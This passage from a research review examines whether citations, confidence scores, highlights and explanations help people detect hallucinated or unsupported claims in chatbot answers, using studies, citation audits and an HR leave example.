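For around 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations (β = 0.29) and irrelevant ones (β = 0.27) both corresponded to a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

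That conclusion is plausible, but the votes can't establish it. An answer that makes more claims can include more citations of both kinds, and users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), so some of their apparent preference for irrelevant citations may be a preference for more content. The citations that the judge labelled irrelevant often came from pages on a related topic, which are much harder to recognise as irrelevant than the random addresses in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Users also voted only on which of two answers was better, so the votes don't show whether they would rely on the one they chose.

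#### An experiment in which nobody could click

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with one of five indicators: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants couldn't click the icons to check the sources, so any effect of the sources had to come from their presence.

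The effects were small. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, source icons led to slightly more trust than a percentage did, but not significantly more than no indicator at all. Ratings of accuracy didn't differ significantly between any two indicators. These results count against the stronger form of the stand-in hypothesis, in which seeing a source is enough to make people believe an answer. They also fit poorly with Ding and colleagues' results, although participants in that study asked their own questions and rated ten answers each, which may have given the citations more weight.

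Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. People who saw a high-confidence indicator gave an average rating of 3.77, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator gave 3.62. The indicator was uninformative, because the researchers had paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, but it shifted ratings by about as much as the answer's correctness did.

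When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness. This is hardly a failing of the indicators, since they are meant for people who don't yet know whether the answer is right. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated the chatbot and didn't have to decide whether to follow its advice or send it to anyone.

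The team had also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, and their comments show how a link or a confidence score can take the place of checking. One said that a link makes it seem like the AI "actually went in and did research". Another took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought the percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. An HR worker who sees "85% confident" beside the 26-week reply could likewise think it describes the policy, when it only describes the model.

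### What people do after they look

If people who open a source judge the claim correctly, the main problem is getting them to open it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a 2025 workshop, Sohn, Hong and Park tried to encourage this by having ChatGPT begin some answers with "I'm not sure". Six people answered obscure trivia questions with its help. Each answer had a "View Source" button that opened either a page supporting the answer or a clearly unrelated one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants couldn't search elsewhere.

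Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of those that didn't. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers that matched the source and 16% of those that didn't. These results fit the hypothesis that citations encourage people to check the source, though people may first need a reason to doubt the answer.

The study had six participants, so its evidence for this is only suggestive, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. Across all trials, participants adopted 55% of the answers with mismatched sources. If they adopted only 16% of the mismatched answers they checked, they must have adopted nearly all of those they didn't check. By the same calculation, they adopted only about 62% of the unchecked answers with matching sources. These two rates for unchecked answers should be similar, because someone who hasn't opened a source presumably can't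 know whether it matches. The gap may come from chance differences between the questions or from an error in the published figures.

The paper also reports that uncertainty reduced adoption more when the source was mismatched (from 60% to 50%) than when it matched (from 63.3% to 56.7%). Each condition had 60 answers, so adoption fell by six answers with a mismatched source and by four with a matching one, a difference of only two answers.

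*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments with a chatbot that makes claims about a dataset, such as that 67.3% of mobile users in South Africa added something to their carts. Each citation leads to the analysis behind the claim, so the setting is closer to grounded generation, with the evidence in the system itself. In each experiment, 90 people reviewed claims that came with citations, with code or with no explanation. When the chatbot made occasional errors, people who had citations seemed to rate the wrong claims as less accurate than people who had code or no explanation did. This offers some support for Kim and colleagues' finding that people accepted wrong answers less often when links were added.

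Opening a source may help less when the mismatch is subtle. Sohn and colleagues used unrelated pages, which are easy to spot. If the 26-week reply cites the rule on parental leave, a reader who opens the rule still has to notice the word "parental" to catch the mismatch.

### How many citations fail to support their claims

People rarely open citations, which would matter little if nearly all citations were sound. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, audited ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They gave each model 11,200 questions from question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange where a good answer takes expertise, such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score how faithfully each citing sentence reflected the page it cited.

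Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku to 44.9%, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. GPT-5 was much better at choosing suitable kinds of sources, such as official institutions, so a model that cites more suitable sources doesn't necessarily report them more accurately.

An answer usually has several citations, so even a low failure rate affects many answers. Claude Sonnet failed on 13.1% of citations and gave 12.7 per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure. If failures were spread independently and every response had that many citations, the figure would be about 83%:

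1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 0.83

The lower figure suggests that failures tend to cluster in certain responses, or that many responses have fewer citations than average. In either case, a reader who finds one sound citation in a response learns little about whether the next one is sound.

Seo and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human judgments on 200 samples for each measure and found substantial agreement. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they could download only 58% of the cited pages, and the missing ones were mostly forums. That reasoning is stronger for source quality than for faithfulness, because a model may report a forum post accurately. The downloaded text could also lack part of a page, which would make a supported claim look fabricated. A claim may also be true even if its citation fails.

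One of their examples shows why it is hard to spot a failed citation from the answer's text. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully every time. The models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and between 80% and 100% of those citations failed.

Opening a source won't always reveal an error, either, because the source itself may be wrong. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the pages these systems cited, a detection tool classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, but if it contains a hallucination that the answer repeats, a reader who opens it will find the false claim confirmed. This is mainly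 a problem for systems that search the web. A staff member who checks a draft against her employer's policy at least knows where the policy came from.

### How many unsupported claims does anyone examine?

The audits and the click rates can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose that a system produces *N* claims with citations, that a share *b* of the claims lack support in the cited source, that people open the source for a share *c*, and that they recognise and reject an unsupported claim with probability *d* once they have opened it. If people are no more likely to open the source of an unsupported claim than any other, then:

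unsupported claims that get through = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

With 1,000 claims, the failure rates found by Seo and colleagues and the click rates from Google and from Ouyang and Narechania give the following:

| Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Sources opened | Unsupported claims examined | Never examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 (lowest failure rate) | 1% | 1 | 122 |
| 123 (lowest failure rate) | 12% | 15 | 108 |
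| 306 (average failure rate) | 1% | 3 | 303 |
| 306 (average failure rate) | 12% | 37 | 269 |
| 449 (highest failure rate) | 12% | 54 | 395 |

People would also miss some of the unsupported claims they examine. In the pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, participants still adopted 16% of the answers that didn't match the source they had opened. At that rate, people would reject 31 of the 37 claims in the fourth row, and 275 of the original 306 would remain.

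The figures come from different systems and users, so the table only gives a sense of scale. The 1% figure probably overstates how often people open a given source, because it counts visits where someone clicked on any cited source, and an overview may cite several. The table also assumes that people are equally likely to open the source of a supported or an unsupported claim, which is harder to judge. If they were twice as likely to open the source of an unsupported claim, but still opened 12% of sources overall, they would check 56 of the 306 unsupported claims instead of 37. The best evidence for the assumption is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people opened links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

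In the same calculation, improving citations from the average failure rate to the lowest removes 183 unsupported claims before anyone opens a source. To remove as many by checking, people would have to open about 60% of the sources and catch every unsupported claim they checked. Only the six participants in the pilot study by Sohn and colleagues opened sources that often, and only when the answer began with "I'm not sure".

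Both *c* and *d* could be quite different for the HR worker. She has one policy on the screen, and a link that jumps to the exact quotation would let her check it in seconds. Unlike most people who search on Google, she also reviews drafts as her job. But even if she followed every link, the outcome would depend entirely on *d*. If she noticed the word "parental" only half the time, half of the 26-week replies citing that rule would still go out after she had checked them.

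## Do highlights and accuracy scores help people find unsupported passages?

An HR worker who follows the link from the 26-week reply can still overlook the word "parental". Marking the reply itself might help more, because if "26 weeks" were in red, she would see which words to compare with the policy. Whether such marks work depends on whether people catch more errors with them and on what people do about the errors the marks miss. Many studies of highlights and scores have measured neither.

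### Ratings of coloured text

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of showing a factuality score in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. The score ran from 0 to 1, and the source appeared on the same screen. There were three designs, each tested with scores for phrases and with scores for single terms. One design coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third underlined every part and printed its score.

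In the first experiment, 104 people saw an answer about Beyoncé's film roles that was about half wrong. In the second, another 104 people saw an answer to an HR question or a medical question, into which the researchers had put errors. Participants rated each design from 1 to 7:

| Design | Trust (first) | Ease of checking (first) | Trust (second) | Ease of checking (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
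| Plain text | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 | 3.67 | 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 4.53 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 4.38 | 3.55 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 | 3.34 | 4.23 |
| Low-scoring terms coloured | 3.49 | 4.88 | 3.18 | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 4.32 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

Participants ranked full colouring of phrases first among the designs in both experiments. All the designs raised trust significantly, except terms with numbers in the second experiment. According to the abstract, people found checking easier with full phrase colouring, but this was significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.03, against p = 0.27 in the second). Numbers on every term made checking seem harder in the second experiment, where the HR answer had 39 scored terms.

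These ratings don't measure whether anyone found an error, because participants never had to point to a wrong phrase or correct one. They also saw the plain text first and then the same text six more times, so they could have found the errors before any colours appeared. The closest thing to a test was a question asking participants to rate the accuracy of the plain answer. In the first experiment, 87 of the 104 participants rated it at or below the midpoint of the scale, as did 91 in the second, so most people noticed from the source alone that something was wrong. Do and colleagues didn't repeat this question for the coloured versions because the wording stayed the same. If they had shown each design to different people and asked all of them about accuracy, they could have tested whether the colours helped.

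The scores were also better than a real system could produce. The researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment. In the second, software generated them by comparing each part of the altered answer with the correct original, which a working system wouldn't have.

People trusted the AI more after the colours had exposed its errors, perhaps because they valued a system that shows its mistakes. Do and colleagues suggest that the scores calibrate trust, since trust rose among people who had thought the plain answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. But the group whose trust fell had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other. People selected for unusually high first ratings also tend to give ratings closer to average the next time, whatever they see in between.

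### Marking doubtful content or hiding it

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked whether an interface should show doubtful content at all. They had 148 employees of their company imagine they were journalists and read four biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, about 15 of which human labelers had marked as wrong. One group saw the text unchanged, a second saw the wrong parts highlighted in orange, and a third saw the correct parts highlighted in blue. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced the wrong parts with a bracketed ellipsis. For the fifth, a model made the wrong parts vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

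After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the Wikipedia article, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate.

| Treatment of the wrong parts | Correct judgments | Opened the article | Trust (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Perceived completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
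| Highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| Only sound parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred the wrong parts. The added trust was reasonable because human labels had ensured that the remaining text was accurate. These people also judged more statements correctly than those who saw the wrong parts highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that removing and blurring both calibrate trust better than plain text does, but neither led to significantly more correct judgments than plain text.

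The poor result for highlighting is surprising, because the highlighted text gave readers everything the shortened text did. Rejecting every orange statement would have been right each time, as would rejecting every statement missing from the shortened text. Yet people made more mistakes when they could read the false claims. They may have remembered a claim but forgotten its colour, or not trusted the highlighting. The highlighting group also opened the article less often than any other group, though the differences in link use weren't significant. With fewer than 30 people in the group, the 12-point gap between highlighting and plain text could be due to chance.

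The quality ratings also need caution. Do and Geyer found no significant loss of completeness or coherence, but completeness was lowest when the incorrect parts were removed, and the groups may have been too small to detect a real difference. Almost no participants had heard of the people in the biographies, and Do and Geyer acknowledge that readers who knew the subject might have noticed that something important was missing.

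### What a reader loses when the system hides text

A staff member who reviews drafts needs to know what the system took out. If it removed both claims from the 26-week reply, she would see only two ellipses. That would be inconvenient, but she would know to look up the length of leave herself. Six people Do and Geyer interviewed before the experiment mostly preferred the ellipsis because they wanted to know that something was missing.

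Vague text gives no such warning. The system might turn the first claim into "Short-term disability leave lasts for a limited time", which is faithful to the policy and ready to send, but doesn't answer the employee's question. The invented approval is harder to make vague, because even "Some approval may be necessary" has no basis in the policy. In the experiment, researchers reviewed the vague sentences by hand and corrected them where necessary.

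False alarms also do more harm when the system hides text than when it highlights it. Suppose a draft correctly says that the policy requires a doctor's certificate, but the detector flags the sentence as unsupported. If the system only highlighted the sentence, the staff member reviewing the draft would check the policy and keep it. If the system deletes the sentence, the reviewer can't tell from the draft which requirement is missing, and the employee may apply without the certificate.

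A detector that misses errors causes the opposite problem. If it had caught three quarters of the errors in the biographies, almost four wrong facts would have remained in each one, and readers might well have trusted the result more than the original. Do and Geyer assumed perfect labels and say that their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that a person has to validate. As a compromise, they suggest hiding doubtful text until the reader moves the cursor over it. They didn't test this, but it would let the reader recover a sentence that the system had wrongly hidden.

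### Underlines that jump to the quotation

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues, mostly at the University of the Arts London, tested coloured underlines that showed how closely a chatbot's quotations matched their sources. Twenty-six creative professionals developed climate stories with the chatbot, which was based on GPT-OSS-120b. It answered from 162 research documents and was supposed to quote them word for word. Each person did one 20-minute task with ordinary citation badges, which opened the source document, and another in which the quotations were also underlined. Green meant a strong match, yellow a partial match and red a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at the corresponding passage.

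Participants hovered over citations 21.4 times on average with the underlines and 3.5 times without them. Xu and colleagues describe this as a six-fold increase in engagement, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were over the quotations, which didn't respond to the cursor in the other version. Both versions had badges, and hovers over those fell from about 90 without the underlines to 30 with them. People may have switched from the badges to the underlines, or the cursor may just have crossed the underlines as they read.

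Source views are a better sign of checking. They rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per person, and total viewing time rose from 105 to 192 seconds, but neither change was significant. Only visits under 30 seconds increased significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. A short visit might be enough when the link leads straight to the quotation. Participants didn't find checking easier with the underlines, though they trusted the system more (5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.58).

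The colours did seem to direct attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both doubtful and well-matched quotations, doubtful ones got an average of 3.24 hovers each and well-matched ones 0.86. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because doubtful quotations were rare and the averages exclude everyone who ignored them.

The researchers later checked all 84 yellow and red quotations and confirmed that 79 were wrong, including 37 fabrications and 36 misattributions. The other five were false alarms. They didn't check the remaining 1,256 quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown. The matching also accepted some paraphrases and omissions, and a near match could score high enough for a green line. Even an exact quotation can be out of context or come from an unreliable source. One participant said that a 100% confidence score increased their trust, while another found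 answers about hydrogen misleading and factually wrong.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether participants found the errors. The version with underlines also included a three-dimensional map of the documents, although only six people clicked on it.

### Experiments that counted errors

The clearest test of detection comes from *HoT* (2025). Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 tag the important facts in a question, then the parts of the answer that used them. The interface showed each pair in matching colours. Readers got arithmetic problems and questions about a short passage, so they had everything they needed to check the answers.

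Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with at most two minutes per answer. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see all ten answers either with colours or without them. The wording was identical in both groups.

| | With colours | Without colours |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

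Students shown the colours worked faster but missed far more errors. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the 17-point drop in accuracy on wrong answers is unlikely to be chance, while the 6-point gain on right answers could easily be. If both differences are real, the colours improve overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models usually are right, but average accuracy doesn't reflect the harm of accepting a wrong answer. In the leave example, a colour linking the draft's "26 weeks" to the rule on parental leave would look like proof that the figure is correct.

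*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether colours that mark doubt make people less likely to agree with a model. In the study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which gave four right answers and four wrong ones. For one group, the interface coloured each word red according to how uncertain the model had been when it generated that word. This group agreed with the model more often than people who saw plain text (73% compared with 67%) and was no more accurate (65% compared with 66%).

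Agreement also rose when the model was wrong, from 52% to 57% according to the main text but from 47% to 58% according to the table of results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The effect of the colours didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers probably rose because models are often confident when they are wrong, so the important words in those answers may have had little colour. Some participants found the colours useful for deciding what to check, but others disliked them.

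Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning. Compared with people who saw plain text, they didn't agree with the model more often, but they clicked links on fewer questions (32% versus 56%) and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But accuracy didn't improve, so there is little sign that the scores adequately replaced the sources.

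These scores measured the model's confidence. A score based on the policy could be more useful to an HR worker, but better highlights or scores may not help much. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 42 professional translators correct machine translations using different kinds of error highlights. Results with human-made highlights differed only modestly from those with automatic ones, and the effect depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. Translators always work with the original beside the draft, so their task is closer to the HR worker's than a medical quiz is.

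### What detectors miss and what they wrongly mark

*SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests how well detectors locate hallucinated passages. People had labelled 10,066 passages as hallucinated, and a language model prompted to find hallucinations marked at least part of 7,542 of them (75%). GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 misses by cause and attributed 64% to mistakes in the human labels. If those attributions are correct, the detector found nearly 90% of the genuine hallucinations and missed about 900. The ones it missed tended to be subtle, such as a claim broader than the source allowed.

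The 75% also includes marks that covered only part of an error. Marks that were too short missed an average of 31 words, more than twice the length of the whole 26-week draft, so they could leave the wrong figure uncoloured.

False alarms are a particular problem in mostly correct text. *SOPO* (2026) trains a model to find hallucinated passages. The hardest cases were often texts with exactly one error, because the detector also marked correct text. The best version scored 0.58 on F1, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of errors found. If those shares were equal, about four in ten marks would be false alarms, and the detector would miss about four in ten errors. As models improve, drafts with a single error should become more common than drafts with many.

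People also mark correct passages as errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), human annotators marked errors in short summaries, and experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. Such mistakes should be less common when the source is a 555-word policy.

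### Why an unmarked phrase can look verified

Suppose a company's model drafts 100 HR replies containing 1,000 phrases, 60 of which have no support in the company's policies. A detector marks 45 of the 60, or 75%, and wrongly marks 5% of the supported phrases. These numbers are invented, but the 75% matches the raw result in SHAM-Bench.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported phrases | 45 | 15 | 60 |
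| Supported phrases | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

About half of the marks are false alarms because supported phrases far outnumber unsupported ones, even though the detector wrongly marks only one supported phrase in twenty. Of the 908 unmarked phrases, 15 (1.7%) are unsupported, compared with 6% of all phrases, so it is reasonable to trust an unmarked phrase a little more. But the staff member may treat 1.7% as zero and stop checking the unmarked text against the policy.

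How much this matters depends on how carefully she would have checked without the detector. The following figures assume that she catches every unsupported phrase with a mark on it, and 80% of the others if she checks them:

| What she does | Unsupported phrases that get through |
|---|---|
| Has no marks and sends everything unchecked | 60 |
| Has no marks and checks every phrase | 12 |
| Has marks and checks only the marked phrases | 15 |
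| Has marks and checks every phrase | 3 |

With the marks, someone who would have checked nothing lets through far fewer errors and has only 92 phrases to check. A careful reader who starts to rely on the marks does slightly worse than before. The last row is probably optimistic, because the errors a detector misses are often subtle ones that a person would miss too.

According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, people trust unlabelled content more when other content has labels, because they assume it passed a fact check. Researchers who study warnings on false news call this the implied truth effect. In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, one participant raised the same concern about text without highlights. Neither study tested drafts written from a document, so the size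 of the effect in an HR tool is unknown.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that the effect would be worst for confident hallucinations, because scores based on consistency miss them. In the leave draft, a system with such scores might mark the invented approval, which varies between attempts, and leave "26 weeks" unmarked. The staff member would check the marked sentence, delete it and feel that the system had worked. She might then be more willing to send the remaining sentence than if nothing had been marked.

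Participants in the experiments by Do and colleagues most liked the design that coloured every phrase by its score, which could strengthen this impression. If an interface colours only low-scoring phrases, an error that the scoring misses has no colour, and a reader can still remember that nobody has confirmed it. With full colouring, the same error appears in green because its score is high.

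## Which explanation style does best when styles are compared directly?

A company could show a justification, a link, a highlight, a score or one of several other options beside the 26-week reply. The results so far can't be used to rank these options, because most experiments tested only one or two formats, and each experiment used its own questions, models and error rates. To rank the styles, researchers need to have comparable people do the same task with different styles. Kim and colleagues did this for justifications and links, and Do and colleagues did it for colour designs, though they compared the designs only by ratings. A few other studies have compared a wider range of styles, but their results differ on which is best.

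### Highlights and prose beside a short text

The comparison closest to the HR task used an old model. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged whether answers to questions about a text of 125 to 175 words were correct, with the text on the screen. Most of the answers came from BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with about 335 million parameters. The rest came from other people, but the researchers told participants that all the answers came from an AI. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers, all with the same style of explanation, and didn't know that half would be wrong.

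The wrong answers were easy to mistake for right ones because BERT had copied them from the text. When asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". He was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, according to the text, but the title was Khagan, which appears earlier in the same sentence. The 26-week draft has the same kind of error, a real phrase from the wrong part of the document.

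Two of the styles showed which words had influenced BERT. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word along the way. Conservative LRP works backwards from the output through the model's layers and divides the credit among the words. The interface highlighted the 15 highest-scoring words because people asked to highlight an explanation had marked about 15 on average.

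| What people saw with the answer | Judged the answer correctly |
|---|---|
| **First set of questions** | |
| No highlights | 79% |
| The answer highlighted in the text | 72% |
| Words that other people had highlighted | 72% |
| Words chosen by conservative LRP | 73% |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 81% |
| **Second set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 73% |
| A sentence copied or paraphrased from the text | 68% |
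| Another person's explanation | 77% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 68% |

None of the differences within either set was significant, but each style had only 15 or 16 participants, and Pafla and colleagues say their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. Whether the answer was right mattered far more than the style. People accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, even though they could have read the whole text in under a minute.

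A designer choosing by helpfulness ratings would not have picked the style with the highest accuracy. Participants rated the human highlights and the highlighted answer significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings and took people longer than human highlights did, but the group that saw them had the highest accuracy. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more thoroughly. But people with no highlights did almost as well, so participants may have ignored the scattered words and read the text.

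Higher trust did not come with more accurate judgments either. People trusted the copied sentences significantly more than ChatGPT's explanations, but both groups judged 81 of 120 answers correctly.

In an earlier stage, 40 other people had answered questions and explained some of their answers in prose. Of their 82 explanations, 60 only copied or paraphrased the text. A few did more. For example, when the right answer for the annual fees for day pupils at British schools was £21,000 and above, one person explained that the other figure in the text, £27,000, was for boarders. Similarly, explaining that 26 weeks is the limit for parental leave would help the HR worker more than either highlighted number. People who saw this kind of explanation had the highest accuracy in the second set of questions, though the lead could be due to chance. When the answer was wrong, they saw an explanation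 from someone who had misread the text.

### Sources, similar cases and five other kinds of explanation

*Fact or Fiction?* (2025) tested explanations in a system that retrieves documents before it answers. In an online experiment with 97 people, participants detected false content more accurately with factual or analogical explanations than with no explanation. These explanations also required more time and mental effort.

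In a related design paper, *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers define these two kinds of explanation and five others, each based on a kind of human reasoning. They built all seven into a GPT-4 tool for customer support staff, using 191 help articles, common questions and forum posts from a mobile phone provider. The examples below are invented, and show what such a tool might display with the 26-week reply:

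| Kind of reasoning | What the tool shows | Example for the leave question |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Links to sources | The policy's section on length of leave |
| Causal | Source phrases coloured by importance | "26 weeks within a one-year period" in the strongest colour |
| Analogical | Similar cases from the database | An earlier question about disability leave, with the answer 20 weeks |
| Transfactual | Related questions the user could ask | "How long is parental leave?" |
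| Counterfactual | Missing information that could change the answer | "Which type of leave are you taking?" |
| Probabilistic | A confidence score from 0 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Deductive | The steps that led to the answer | "Found the leave policy, read the section on length, took the limit" |

Sources and similar cases both give the user something to compare with the answer, which may be why they helped people detect false content. In the analogical example, the staff member would see 20 weeks next to 26 and have a reason to open the policy. Some of the eight experienced AI users who tried the tool were suspicious of an answer when an alternative differed from it, and believed it more when the alternatives agreed. But agreement can mislead users. If the tool retrieved earlier questions about parental leave, every case would give 26 weeks and seem to confirm the draft.

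The extra time is another possible cause. People who had to read an explanation may have caught more errors because they also read the answer more carefully. An experiment could test this by making a group with no explanation spend just as much time on each answer.

The eight users wanted clickable links to sources but found similar cases cluttered, too long and hard to interpret, although both kinds of explanation had helped in the experiment. They also complained that the confidence scores, which the tool calculated from cosine similarity, were always high, and one worried that the scores would encourage blind trust. Several users wanted to see a score only when the AI was uncertain. Reinhard and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the seven features helped people find errors, and none of the eight users worked in customer support.

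### Choosing between two answers

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had 21 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to 30 questions and say which they trusted more. The better answer in each pair came from relevant passages. The other came from passages that covered only one aspect of the topic, or from the model's memory with no passages at all. Participants chose on a five-point scale, then saw the same pair with one of three kinds of explanation and chose again:

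- source attribution: a list of supporting passages for the better answer, and a note that the other answer had "no traceable origin"
- factual grounding: the same kind of passages, but linked to individual statements, and a note that the other answer's claims couldn't be reliably checked against sources
- information coverage: a note that the better answer covered several aspects of the topic, and a note listing what the other one might have missed

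Without explanations, participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). With explanations, they chose it in 165 (55%). In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from people who had at first trusted both answers equally.

The three kinds of explanation each had 100 comparisons. Factual grounding led to 27 of the switches, source attribution to 23 and information coverage to 19. The paper's introduction says that source attribution had the strongest effect, but its results put factual grounding first. The study can't rank the three, because these differences are small enough to be chance and each kind of explanation had its own ten questions. The information coverage set included opinion questions, such as which Marvel film is best, where people could judge an answer's breadth without help. The results also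 depend heavily on six participants, who completed every batch of questions and so made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

The overall shift from 28% to 55% is large, but participants didn't have to check anything, because the notes told them outright which answer was weaker. In the tests of source attribution and factual grounding, the researchers defined the worse answer as one written without sources, though such an answer can still be correct. The experiment measured how often people accept a true warning, and in 135 comparisons they still didn't choose the better answer.

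Participants' comments help explain why. They often preferred a clear or practical answer, such as one naming specific resources. Examples made an answer seem more trustworthy whether or not they were true. Some participants dismissed sources as unnecessary for subjective questions, but on factual topics a quoted source was often the deciding factor. Others relied on what they already knew. One participant found a broad answer less useful because the question was specifically about meat dishes.

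The preference for practical answers could be a problem for the HR worker. The model invented the sentence "Your manager has to approve the application", but it could make the draft seem more useful because it gives the employee something to do next.

### Comparing examples or reading reasons

In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave participants a task with no reference document. Ninety-five people read a short "mystery post" and a writing sample from each of two authors, then decided which author had written the post. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, and the prediction was wrong in half the cases.

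One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw a rationale, which described similarities and differences in style, such as punctuation. A third saw the mystery post rewritten in each author's style. The real author's version should need fewer changes, so people could compare the two rewrites with the original and judge for themselves. A fourth saw both the rationale and the rewrites. Small open models produced all the material, with Qwen2.5-14B making the predictions and Llama 3 8B writing the rewrites.

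No style improved overall accuracy. With every style, people became somewhat more accurate when the AI's prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Using Schemmer and colleagues' approach, Bao and colleagues found that the rewrites supported appropriate reliance. People balanced accepting good predictions and resisting bad ones better when they saw either style alone than when they saw both styles or only the prediction. Those who saw both styles were the most likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong prediction. All four groups became more confident after seeing the AI's prediction, and confidence rose most in the two groups that saw rationales.

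The ratios may not be the same as those in other studies, because the paper defines them in two ways. Its wording matches Schemmer's definition, but its formulas divide by every case in which the AI was right (for RAIR) or wrong (for RSR), including those where the person had already given the same answer. For the staff member who answered 100 made-up questions about leave, the formulas would lower her RAIR from 15/25 (0.60) to 15/75 (0.20) and her RSR from 12/15 (0.80) to 12/25 (0.48). Under these formulas, a group's score depends partly on how well its members did before they saw any advice. With only about 24 people per group, differences in that initial performance could affect the comparison between styles.

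The result for rewrites doesn't show how many hallucinations an HR worker would catch, because the participants had no text they could check to find out who wrote the post. An HR tool could also show alternatives side by side, though none of these studies tested such a display. For example, it could show "short-term disability leave: 20 weeks" next to "parental leave: 26 weeks" and let the staff member pick the one that fits the question.

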